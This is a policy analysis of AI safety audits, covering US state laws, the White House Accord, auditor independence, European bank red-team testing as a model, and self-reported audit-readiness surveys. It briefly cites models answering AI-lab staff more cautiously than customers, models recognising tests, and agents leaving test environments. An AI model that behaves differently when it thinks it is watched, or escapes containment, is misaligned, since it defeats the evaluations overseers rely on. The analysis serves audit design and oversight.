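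The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, oversees the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force has no statutory authority, so it can't fine a company that misses a deadline (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The White House has considered giving the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Clayton could also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

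State law may give the promises some legal force in the meantime. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A signatory that announced an independent audit it hadn't commissioned might be breaking the law, even though the Accord lets it skip the audit. California's register could also affect the auditors hired in December, because most signatories are headquartered there.

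### Testing, checking and judging

The word "audit" can mean that an outsider tests the model, checks that the company followed its own framework, or judges whether that framework is good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework allows a model's release if fewer than 5% of attacks get past its biological-weapons safeguards. The red team tries 200 attacks, eight of them (4%) succeed, and the company releases the model. A compliance auditor compares the logs with the framework, finds that the approval came after the test, and reports full compliance.

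An external evaluator with better attack methods then succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts, exposing a fault in the model that the company's test missed. The auditor's report is still accurate, because the company did what it had promised.

Someone judging the framework would object to the 5% limit itself, because careful record-keeping cannot make it safe. Even at the company's own rate of 4%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰).

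| Instrument | Testing the model | Checking that the company followed its framework | Judging whether the framework is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The attorney general, who can sue; no auditor | Nobody, as long as it covers the ten subjects |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The company | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Not part of a compliance audit |
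| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty | No duty, but standards for those who do it | No duty |
| Virginia's HB 797 | No duty | No duty; a study of licensing | No duty |
| White House Accord | The internal team monitors safety; an outside auditor or evaluator may test the controls | The outside auditor and the board committee | Nobody named |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from transparency to verification. The law requires auditors to verify compliance, but not to attack the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 leaves the choice of rules entirely to companies. Yearly confirmation that a company follows its rules is worth little if the rules are weak.

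Lawmakers had good reason to avoid judging the frameworks. Researchers disagree about which tests predict real danger, and a state agency that approved a threshold in January might have to defend it after a much stronger model came out in June. The EU has taken on more of this work, though its AI Office is too small to do it for every release.

The accusations against OpenAI take different kinds of work to check. Anyone can look for the missing risk tiers in the system cards, as the Midas Project did. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to settle, because whether OpenAI followed its framework depended on how autonomous the model was. A compliance auditor would have needed an external evaluator's help to judge the model's autonomy.

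### Who can do the audits, and who pays

Avani Desai's main criticism of the Accord is that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Without these definitions, two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

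She gives the example of a firm that helped to design a developer's safety controls and then assessed them within a narrow scope. Customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. To prevent this, Desai wants assessors to:

- disclose commercial relationships before they start, and document how they manage conflicts;
- work to defined criteria and explain their methods;
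- have someone independent review the quality of their work;
- report what they examined, what they left out and any serious findings.

Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as Desai discloses (it has also surveyed companies about their readiness for them). Stricter rules on accreditation would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. Her list is still sensible, and most of it would be easy to check. Accreditation needs the most care, because the people best at breaking models often work at small nonprofits or universities, which may not have the money or patience for it. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

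In Illinois and under the Accord, the developer hires its own auditor. The Transparency Coalition compares this with accounting, where large firms risk their reputation on every set of accounts they audit, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example equally supports the worry that reputational risk may not stop an auditor from approving bad accounts, since Andersen had a great deal to lose and approved Enron's anyway. METR avoided some of the pressure to please a paying client by reviewing Anthropic without payment, but a yearly legal requirement can't depend on unpaid work.

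The state could choose the auditor and bill the developer, or require developers to change auditors every few years. Either would make an auditor less dependent on pleasing one client. Both need a reasonable number of audit firms to choose from, and it isn't clear that there are enough.

#### How many people would it take?

METR's review of one section of an Anthropic risk report took about 138 person-days. SB 53 frameworks cover ten subjects. If auditing each subject took as long as that review, one company would need 1,380 person-days and the six Accord signatories would need 8,280, or about 38 people working full time for a year. This estimate is very rough. METR was investigating a difficult scientific question, while an auditor could check a yearly update of the framework in a morning. But a serious inspection of how a company protects its model's parameters might take longer than METR's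 review.

Finding the right thirty-eight people is difficult, even for a wealthy industry. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Developers have an obvious reason to hire anyone with that knowledge themselves.

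The field is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Such moves aren't improper and can spread useful knowledge. A rule barring anyone with recent ties to a developer from auditing would exclude many of the best candidates, so a waiting period of a year or two before auditing a former employer may be more realistic.

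#### Access to people as well as files

An auditor might need the model's internal parameters, test results, red-team transcripts and incident reports. Chiodo thinks documents alone are nearly useless, because an auditor with a million of them can't get anything done, so he mainly wants access to staff. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports his view, since the people who wrote the ambiguous rule could have explained what they meant.

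In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. This would solve much of the access problem, but it could make evaluators less independent, because those who work and socialise with a company's staff may find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the proposal was a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although developers already worry about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors.

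Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Her concern is realistic, because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October study. SB 53's rule for published documents would be a useful model. If the developer had to explain each redaction and keep the original for five years, the attorney general could later check whether the explanation was honest.

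The model may also respond differently to an auditor than to a customer. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously and with longer, more critical reasoning. Auditors who work only through a company's internal accounts could therefore get slightly flattering results. They should run part of each test through accounts that look like an ordinary customer's.

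#### The Center for Democracy and Technology's criteria

The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also stresses the difficulty of building evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of three ways a badly designed system could fail, which are good criteria for judging the American schemes.

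An audit should examine the most consequential ways AI could cause harm. Illinois's law does reasonably well on paper, because developers' frameworks must cover catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the internal use of models. Whether audits examine these harms in practice depends on what each developer puts in its framework. The Accord lets the company and its auditor set the scope, so they could agree to exclude internal testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

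It should also cover the harms that affect people most. The Illinois law is much weaker here, because a framework about catastrophes need not cover discrimination, bad medical advice or a leak like the online shop's. States can address those harms in other laws, but a company that passes its yearly audit may let customers assume that the auditor checked everything. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, whose audits seem to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

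An audit should protect the public more than it protects AI companies. A developer facing a lawsuit could present a clean compliance report as proof of care, even if its framework set a low standard. Publishing the report's scope and exclusions next to its conclusion would make that harder. The auditors hired under the Accord could do this from their first report, without waiting for Illinois in 2028, if they put it in their contracts now.

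## European banks: red-team tests run under a regulator's rules

AI developers in Illinois have until 2028 to bring in an outside auditor, but British financial regulators have overseen red-team attacks on banks since 2014. In these tests, called threat-led penetration tests, hired hackers attack the systems a bank uses every day, copying the methods of criminals or hostile states that might target it. A regulator follows the test from start to finish. Most of the bank's staff, including the security team that should stop the attack, don't know it is a test.

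These tests cover a bank's defences as a whole, whereas ordinary penetration tests often look for technical faults in a single system. They weren't designed for AI. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes attacks that also target a bank's people and procedures, to find out whether the bank can detect an intruder and respond.

### From voluntary tests to a legal duty

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the tenth anniversary of CBEST, the British programme. In May 2018 the ECB published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a common framework that national authorities could adopt. Denmark's central bank began its tests in January 2019, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT*. Banks there took part voluntarily.

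The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial firms to run these tests since January 2025. Article 26 requires a test on live systems at least every three years, though regulators can change how often a particular firm must test. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover banks whose failure could damage the wider financial system, as well as clearing houses and the largest payment firms, exchanges and insurers. Regulators can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test.

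By March 2026, about 80 banking groups had received notice of a compulsory test, an official said at a seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

### One test from notice to attestation

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Bank sends the regulator a project plan, the name of the person in charge and a code name | Within 3 months of the notice |
| Bank's board approves the scope, and the bank sends it to the regulator | Within 6 months of the notice |
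| Outside firm gathers intelligence on likely attackers | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Red team attacks | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team reports | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Defenders report, and both sides replay the attack | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Bank sends a summary of findings and a remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of hearing that the regulator has found both reports complete |
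| Regulator issues an attestation | No fixed limit |

A bank being tested appoints a control team lead to manage the test from inside. According to *Building cyber resilience in practice*, from Luxembourg's banking association (ABBL), the lead is typically the head of information security, supported by a few senior experts and increasingly a project manager. The team stays small because every extra member could reveal the test.

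The control team lists all the bank's critical functions and explains why each is in or out of the test. It also proposes "flags", the targets the red team will try to reach. One flag at this bank might be the ability to approve a payment. The regulator's test manager reviews the scope, and the bank can't go ahead until the regulator approves it.

An outside intelligence firm then researches the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that could pass for the bank's own, and revealing posts by employees. The firm proposes attack scenarios, and the control team lead chooses at least three, one of which may involve a speculative future threat.

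The red team writes a plan, which the control team and the regulator must both approve. During the attack, it might trick an employee into opening a malicious file, take over an office computer and search shared folders for a password to the payment system. It reports its progress at least once a week. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login, so it can test the next layer of defence. The control team lead can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or disrupt services.

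Afterwards the lead tells the defenders, known as the blue team, what happened. The red team's report covers both successful and failed attacks, and any leg-ups. The defenders match each step of the attack with whatever they detected and the relevant log entries. Both teams then replay the attack together and work on the weaknesses it exposed, which is called purple teaming.

For every finding, the remediation plan must give the cause, the proposed fix, its priority, the expected completion date and the people responsible. It must also describe the risk of not fixing the problem.

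The process takes about 60 weeks, plus any time the regulator needs for its approvals, if the bank uses all the time allowed, gathering intelligence takes four weeks and the attack lasts the minimum twelve. The outside specialists work for only part of that time. Sinn (2022), of Germany's central bank, estimated 25 person-days for intelligence, 100 for the red team, and 20 for overheads and closing the test. The total of 145, which leaves out the work of the bank's own staff and the regulator, is almost the same as Ofcom's 143 for testing one chatbot for one harm.

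The regulator needs a test manager and at least one alternate for each test. If 80 banking groups each ran a 60-week test every three years, about 31 tests would be under way at any time. The ECB can assign some of these tests to national authorities. The European Commission strongly encourages regulators not to let test managers supervise the same bank in other ways during the test, so that the bank can treat the test as a chance to learn.

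### Who may attack a bank

| Requirement | Outside red team | Outside intelligence firm | Bank's own testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest team | A manager and two testers | A manager and one other specialist | A lead and two testers |
| Experience | 5 years for the manager, 2 for each tester | 5 years for the manager, 2 for the other specialist | All employed by the bank or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months |
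| References | 5 | 3 | No set number |
| Earlier assignments, counted across the team | 5 | 3 | No set number |

The outside firms and any internal testers must be insured against misconduct and negligence. Testers must also hold certification from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. These requirements are much firmer than the "indicative" qualifications in the EU's code for AI models. If a bank can't find a fully qualified outside team, it may hire a less qualified one, but it has to reduce the extra risk and record how it did so.

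A financial firm may use its own testers only if the regulator approves, after checking that there are enough resources and no conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence must come from outside the firm, and every third test needs an external red team. A team that combines internal and external testers counts as internal. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use external testers.

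The bank chooses and pays its testers, much as AI developers will choose and pay their auditors in Illinois. But before the bank signs with them, the regulator sees the testers' credentials and can block the contract. In Britain, regulators also press banks to change testing firms between tests. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) warns of closer scrutiny for banks that don't.

An AI version of these rules would need lower experience requirements, at least for now. None of the Chinese AI testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had more than four years of red-teaming experience, which is too little to manage a bank's red team. Experienced security testers could lead some AI tests, but they would need colleagues who understand language models.

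### What the attestation confirms

An attestation is the regulator's confirmation that the bank ran the test according to the rules. It records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack in days, the documents the regulator examined and whether the bank used internal testers. The rules don't require it to include any findings, so a bank can get the same attestation whether its testers reached every flag or none.

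Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, deliberately considers a test successful if the participants carried it out correctly. This makes sense because a bank that could fail because of what the testers found would have a reason to choose an easy scope and weak testers. The attestation lets regulators in other countries accept the test without repeating it.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the regulator can refuse to issue an attestation if a bank lets its defenders find out about the test. If a bank breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, the ECB can end the test and order a new one. The bank's regular supervisors separately assess the results and the remediation plan.

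An attestation shows that a bank has met its duty to test, but not that its defences are good. It is like a compliance audit of an AI developer's safety framework, except that the regulator follows the test as it happens, which makes it much harder for the bank to write the records afterwards.

Banks may treat a compulsory test as a formality. At the Eurofi seminar, one official said that banks must comply with DORA but that compliance alone doesn't make them resilient.

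### What supervisors found

The Bank of England's report covers 13 CBEST tests in 2025. Testers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic:

- computers without the latest security updates, or with inconsistent settings;
- weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or open shared folders;
- accounts with more access than their users needed;
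- networks without enough internal barriers to stop an intruder moving around;
- monitoring too poorly tuned to detect an attack early;
- helpdesks that did little or nothing to check a caller's identity.

The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic security. This suggests that the sector is slow to fix well-known problems, even after more than a decade of tests. It doesn't prove that individual banks ignored earlier findings, since different firms may have taken part each year.

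The 469 successes are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and the report doesn't show how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. The EU's rules require red teams to record failed attacks too, so European supervisors could publish success rates without naming any bank.

The firms also rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers. On average, their scores exceeded the targets in all four areas. The report doesn't describe any independent check of these scores. They also can't be compared directly with the results of the attacks, because a firm may know a lot about likely attackers and still have weak passwords. But a board that saw only the scores would have had a much more favourable view of its firm's security than one that also read the red team's report.

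Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, also surveys financial firms on their resilience. It states that participants report their own level and that nobody verifies the answers. A survey can cover many more firms than a 60-week test, and it would be interesting to compare the answers of firms that have done both.

### What AI testing could borrow

The banking rules go further than the rules of engagement Sinha and colleagues proposed for AI red teams, because they specify what each report must contain and give a regulator a say before the attack starts.

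The requirement to report failed attacks may be the most useful one to copy, because AI developers choose what to put in their system cards. A bank's red team has to list the flags it didn't reach and any departures from the approved plan. Bank managers also find it harder to stop an embarrassing test, as managers at the Chinese weather-forecasting project did, because the test manager has to agree when the attack ends.

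A developer could also write a scope document that lists all its models, including those only its staff use, and gives a reason for each one it leaves out of scope. This would take some work. A company speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that organisations may soon run large numbers of AI agents and will need inventories of them.

When a bank's testers get a leg-up, such as a login, they record when they received it and what kind of help it was. A reader can then separate what the testers achieved alone from what they did after getting help. This is a good way to handle a problem that AISI met by accident, when a set-up error gave AI models a head start in its simulated network.

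The rules on containment are also relevant after the break-in at Hugging Face. A bank's red team must have "kill switches" that stop its tools at a set date or at the edge of the agreed scope, and it must remove any malicious software when it finishes. Developers need similar controls that AI agents can't switch off.

DORA also allows pooled testing, in which several financial firms that share a supplier take part in one test of its systems. Companies that build on the same AI model could do the same and avoid a lot of repeated work. They would still have to test their own products, because a fault like the online shop's leak can come from a tool that the model's supplier has never seen.

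### Fast releases and unclear failures

The biggest difference is how quickly AI developers release new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the twelve-week attack alone would have taken most or all of the time between them. A developer with three major releases a year would launch three or four models during a 60-week test.

Fitting outside tests of this size into AI developers' release schedules would be harder than staffing them, though people with the right skills would be difficult to find. Testing 80 banking groups once every three years, at 145 person-days per test, takes about 3,900 person-days a year. Testing three major releases a year from each of ten AI developers would take 4,350. Either total is the work of about twenty full-time specialists.

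Even for banks, three years between tests may be too long, because a test based on the attackers of 2025 may be a poor guide to those of 2028. An official told the Eurofi seminar that 38% of the major incidents banks report relate to changes in their IT. A company speaker said that attacks which once took weeks to prepare now take days, partly because of AI. Fiedler (2026) reported in *EZB fordert von Banken Aktionspläne gegen KI-Cyberangriffe* that the ECB had given major banks until the end of October to present measures against faster, AI-driven attacks.

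A language model's responses also vary from one attempt to the next. If a red team gets a false payment approved once, it has shown that the route exists, and the bank can close that route and try it again. But the courier trick worked on the shop's bot in only seven of 50 attempts, so a single failed retest would be almost no evidence that a fix had worked. An AI version of the red team's report would have to include the number of attempts as well as the flags reached.

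Banks and regulators can agree in advance on what counts as reaching a flag. Some AI failures are just as clear, such as revealing a stranger's address. Others depend on judgment. Experts may disagree, for example, about whether a model has given meaningful help with a biological weapon. A developer and a regulator could still agree on a threshold before the test and write down what would happen if the model crossed it, but they would be less sure that the threshold marked a real danger.

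A bank can keep a red-team test secret by telling only a small control team. AI developers have no equivalent safeguard, because a model may recognise a test from the task itself.

Some tests already used in finance are better suited to frequent releases. DORA requires at least yearly tests of all systems that support critical functions, and clearing houses must check for weaknesses before they install or update the software behind those functions. DNB, the Dutch central bank, also oversees a type of test called ART, which lets a firm choose a scope to suit its level of security.

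An AI developer could run a short set of repeatable tests before every release and a long, supervised attack once a year. The short tests would cover what the new model can do. The yearly attack would be more useful for things that change slowly, such as how well the company protects its models' parameters and whether its staff notice when an agent leaves its test environment.

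## Surveys of companies that rate their own readiness for an AI audit

Much of what outsiders know about the readiness of companies that use AI comes from surveys in which managers rate their own organisations. Unlike large European banks, most of these companies don't have a regulator watching while hired hackers attack them. Two American surveys from 2026 asked about passing an AI audit. In one, 74% of respondents believed their organisation could pass, while in the other, 78% lacked strong confidence that theirs could.

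### What the two surveys asked

The optimistic result comes from Schellman (2026), which sells accredited AI audits, and the pessimistic one comes from the *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) by Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm.

| | Schellman | Grant Thornton |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI | 950 US business leaders, all senior executives or people who report to them |
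| Companies | At least 500 employees and $100 million in yearly revenue | Ten industries, from banking to media |
| Dates | 13 April to 11 May 2026 | 23 February to 18 March 2026 |
| What respondents judged | Whether they could pass an AI compliance audit today | How confident they were of passing an independent AI governance audit in 90 days |
| Main result | 74% believe they could pass | 78% lack strong confidence |
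| What the sponsor sells | AI audits and certification | Advice on AI governance and compliance readiness |

The wording in the table is close to each firm's own, but neither firm's public summary includes the complete question with its answer options, so readers can't tell whether the 74% includes people who answered "probably". Schellman gives its full report only to people who fill in a form.

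### How both results could be true

Grant Thornton appears to have counted only people who chose "very confident", so a fairly confident manager would be part of the 78%. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 security chiefs at large US companies, shows how much this choice can affect the result. Pentera, which sells security testing, asked, "how would you describe your confidence defending your AI ecosystem from cyberattacks?" Only 1% were very confident, 78% were somewhat confident and 21% were not very confident. It would be accurate to report either that 79% of the security chiefs felt confident or that 99% lacked strong confidence.

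The same thing could explain the whole difference between Schellman's and Grant Thornton's results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same 100 companies answered both surveys.

| Real opinion | Companies | Could you pass? | Are you very confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Fairly confident | 52 | Yes | No |
| Not confident | 26 | No | No |

Schellman would report that 74% could pass, and Grant Thornton that 78% lacked strong confidence.

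The time frames also differ, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. A company can write missing policies and fix its records in 90 days, so more companies should expect to pass in 90 days than today. But some of Grant Thornton's respondents may have imagined a real auditor arriving in three months, which could have made them more cautious.

The results also depend on who answered. Schellman surveyed people who work on AI. They know more about their company's controls, but many were in effect assessing their own work. About three-quarters of Grant Thornton's respondents worked in operations or finance. Their jobs clearly affected some of their answers. For example, 39% of technology chiefs thought their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of operations chiefs.

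Seniority may have a similar effect. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 senior leaders. Half of the leaders reported a formal AI risk programme, but only 36% of the practitioners did, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. With so few leaders, the 14-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce, and the two groups may work for different companies. Asking a manager and a tester at the same company would be better.

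Companies that use AI more are more confident of passing an AI audit. In Grant Thornton's survey, 74% of leaders with "fully integrated" AI were very confident (a figure unrelated to Schellman's 74%), compared with 7% of those still piloting it. According to Grant Thornton's *Readiness failures limit growth from AI adoption*, the fully integrated group made up only 14% of respondents but nearly half of those who were very confident. Schellman's respondents may simply have come from companies further along in adopting AI, since 46% already had AI agents in production.

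The American Arbitration Association's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It* also links adoption to governance, with 60% of organisations that used AI extensively reporting an enforced governance framework, compared with 5% of moderate users. Companies may learn to govern AI as they use more of it, but optimistic executives may also be more likely both to call their company's AI "fully integrated" and to rate its audit prospects as excellent. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) advises companies to demand evidence when their teams claim full integration, but the firm's own survey relied on respondents' unverified answers.

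### What "only 27%" means

Schellman also found that 27% of respondents described their AI governance programme as fully mature. Its press release was headlined "74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI, Only 27% Actually Are". *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) repeated the claim to accountants. CIO Dive correctly reported that 27% "described their programs as fully mature".

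Nobody audited these companies, so the survey can't show how many were ready. The 74% and the 27% are both opinions from the same respondents. A company can pass an audit with a programme it still wants to improve, or fail with one it calls mature. Schellman itself notes in *Enterprise Reality* (2026) that "confidence and maturity are not the same thing", which is a good reason not to use one to correct the other.

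Grant Thornton's figure was distorted in the opposite direction. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reported that nearly eight in ten executives said their company "couldn't pass" an audit, when many of them may have thought it probably could. Grant Thornton also wrote that companies with fully integrated AI were "10 times more likely to pass", when they were actually ten times more likely to be very confident of passing. In its press release, the firm is more careful, stating that the answers are perceptions and that "audit" is used only as a concept.

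Both surveys therefore measure self-assessed readiness, not demonstrated compliance. Schellman's other results give some reason to doubt the 74% who believed they could pass an audit. Only 57% of respondents reported a formal AI governance policy and 44% had procedures for AI incidents, and an auditor would probably ask for both. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 17% of respondents believed they could pass but reported no formal policy, and at least 30% believed this but had no incident procedures.

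An older survey shows a similar mismatch. In July 2025, AuditBoard, a risk and audit software company since renamed Optro, reported that only 25% of organisations said they had a fully implemented AI governance programme (*New Research Finds Only 25 Percent of Organizations Report a Fully Implemented*, 2025). According to Accounting Today's *For AI governance, execution lags far behind ambition*, 92% of the survey's 412 respondents were confident they could see how their suppliers used AI, but only 67% of organisations formally assessed the risks of suppliers' AI. At least a quarter were therefore confident without a formal assessment.

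### How many companies attack their own AI

A company can have a complete set of policies without ever having red-teamed its AI. Estimates of how many companies red-team their AI vary widely.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IANS, 113 security chiefs, 2026 | Using AI-specific red-teaming and adversarial testing | 16% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Tenable, 1,025 IT and security staff, 2025 | AI-specific security testing, such as red-teaming | 26% |
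| Pentera, 300 security chiefs, December 2025 | Including AI systems in penetration tests | 52% |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | A process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | 64% |
| HackerOne, 303 security leaders, early 2026 | Formal security testing of most of their AI systems | 66% |

Surveys report higher figures when they ask about broader activities. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) asked about red-teaming itself, and also found that 71% of organisations had never tested their AI adversarially and 37% said doing so wasn't a priority. The sample is small. The 16% figure represents about 18 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24% even if the respondents were a random sample. But Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Number of AI Security Incidents* (2025) reports a fairly similar 26% from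 the much larger survey for Tenable.

HackerOne sells security testing by outside researchers. Stephens's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* lists seven methods that its respondents use, including scanning for known weaknesses and monitoring live systems, so "formal security testing" could mean much less than red-teaming. Pentera found that only 4% of companies had added no AI-related scenarios to their attack exercises. But its scenarios included AI-written phishing messages, which test whether employees are fooled and needn't involve the company's own AI.

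Some high figures for "red-teaming" measure the use of AI to attack other systems, rather than the red-teaming of AI itself. The SANS Institute found that 61% of practitioners used AI in red-team work in this sense, up from 33% a year earlier. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) uses the term in the same way.

There is less evidence on how often companies test. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* asked organisations whether they had a set process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share answering yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once. Either kind of assessment may consist only of a questionnaire sent to the supplier.

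#### Who would do the testing

Lack of expertise seems to be a bigger barrier than budget. When Pentera asked respondents for their two biggest barriers to securing AI, half chose a lack of internal expertise, 30% chose unclear testing methods and 17% chose budget. Most respondents (56%) said several teams shared responsibility, while 20% said the security team alone was responsible.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), based on 300 responses, found that security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations. HackerOne's respondents described a mix of internal security staff, AI engineers and outside providers, and 54% planned to start using outside AI testers within a year. If they all do, they will compete with AISI and the frontier developers for the same few specialists.

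Auditors are short of skills too. Security Informed (2025) reports that only 28% of leading internal auditors were confident their teams could audit AI risks effectively. These answers don't show how large the shortage is. A count of testers and the hours they spent on each system would be more useful for planning a team.

### Who paid for the surveys

Nearly all these figures come from companies with something to sell. Schellman audits AI programmes, Grant Thornton helps companies prepare them, and AuditBoard sells software to run them. All three businesses benefit from a gap between confidence and readiness. The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit, but Google paid for its governance survey and helped write the questions. Tenable's *How Complexity and Weak AI Security Put Cloud Environments at Risk* (2025) discloses that the security company commissioned the alliance's other survey.

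Survey answers can be accurate even when the sponsor has a commercial interest in them. Pentera, for example, published fairly high rates of testing, although a security chief who reads that most competitors already test may also feel pressure to buy. The commercial interest probably distorts the choice of questions and headlines more than the answers, as with Schellman's "actually are". Sponsors could easily reduce the problem by publishing the full questionnaire, with every answer option, next to the headline figure.

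### Asking for the test record

Finding out how far a company's confidence matches its evidence requires asking for the evidence. Optro itself advises internal auditors who are told "we have this under control" to ask for documentation and test the controls. Outsiders have checked companies' claims this way in hiring and defence, but a survey could do it too.

An assessor would start with a list of all the company's AI systems and ask the executive in charge to predict the share for which the company can produce a complete test record within five working days. The assessor would then pick systems at random and ask for each one's latest adversarial test, the fix for the most serious finding, and the retest. A record with no findings can still count as complete if the log shows what the testers tried.

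Take an invented company with 200 AI systems, whose security chief predicts 90%. The assessor draws 30.

| What the company produces | Systems |
|---|---|
| Test of the current version, with any fix and retest | 18 |
| Test of an older version only | 5 |
| Test with a serious finding, but no retest | 4 |
| No adversarial test | 3 |

The company has shown complete records for 60% of the 30 systems sampled. The true share for the whole company is probably between 41% and 77%, so the prediction of 90% was clearly too high. The check takes two hours per system, so 60 hours in total, or about eight working days. The company can also use the table to decide what to do next, which it couldn't do with a confidence score.

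The hardest part may be getting a complete list of the company's AI systems. Only 34% of organisations keep a formal inventory of AI models, according to Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps*, and IANS found that 23% periodically audit theirs. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 82% of enterprises have AI agents they didn't know about. A random sample from an incomplete list would make the company look better than it is, because the unlisted systems probably haven't been tested. The assessor should compare the list with purchase records, cloud accounts and network logs, and add any missing systems before drawing the sample.

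A purely random sample could also miss the few systems that could do the most damage. The assessor can check all of those, sample from the rest, and report the two results separately. A company could write a record after receiving the request, so the assessor should compare its dates with the original logs and repeat a few of the attacks. Even a record that passes these checks may describe a weak test.

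A survey firm couldn't do all this for 525 companies, but it could check a sample. About 390 of Schellman's respondents believed they could pass an audit. The firm could have chosen 50 of them at random, asked each to show an independent assessor the records for five systems, and promised not to name them. Some would refuse, and the published result should count them separately, since companies with poor records have the most reason to refuse. Even without any checking, a survey could ask when the company last red-teamed its newest AI system and how many findings are still open, which leaves less room for optimism than asking whether it would pass an audit.

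## Hiring software and defence contractors: declared compliance that was later checked

Nobody checked managers' answers to the readiness surveys, but outsiders have checked companies' declarations in two other American cases. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit, and the Pentagon requires contractors to score their own cybersecurity. Neither rule involves red-teaming, but both relied for years on self-reporting, and outsiders found far more problems than the companies had reported.

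### New York's bias audits

New York City's 2021 Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test each hiring tool every year, to post the results publicly and to tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The duty to audit took effect in July 2023.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is the share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, keep using the tool and comply with this law.

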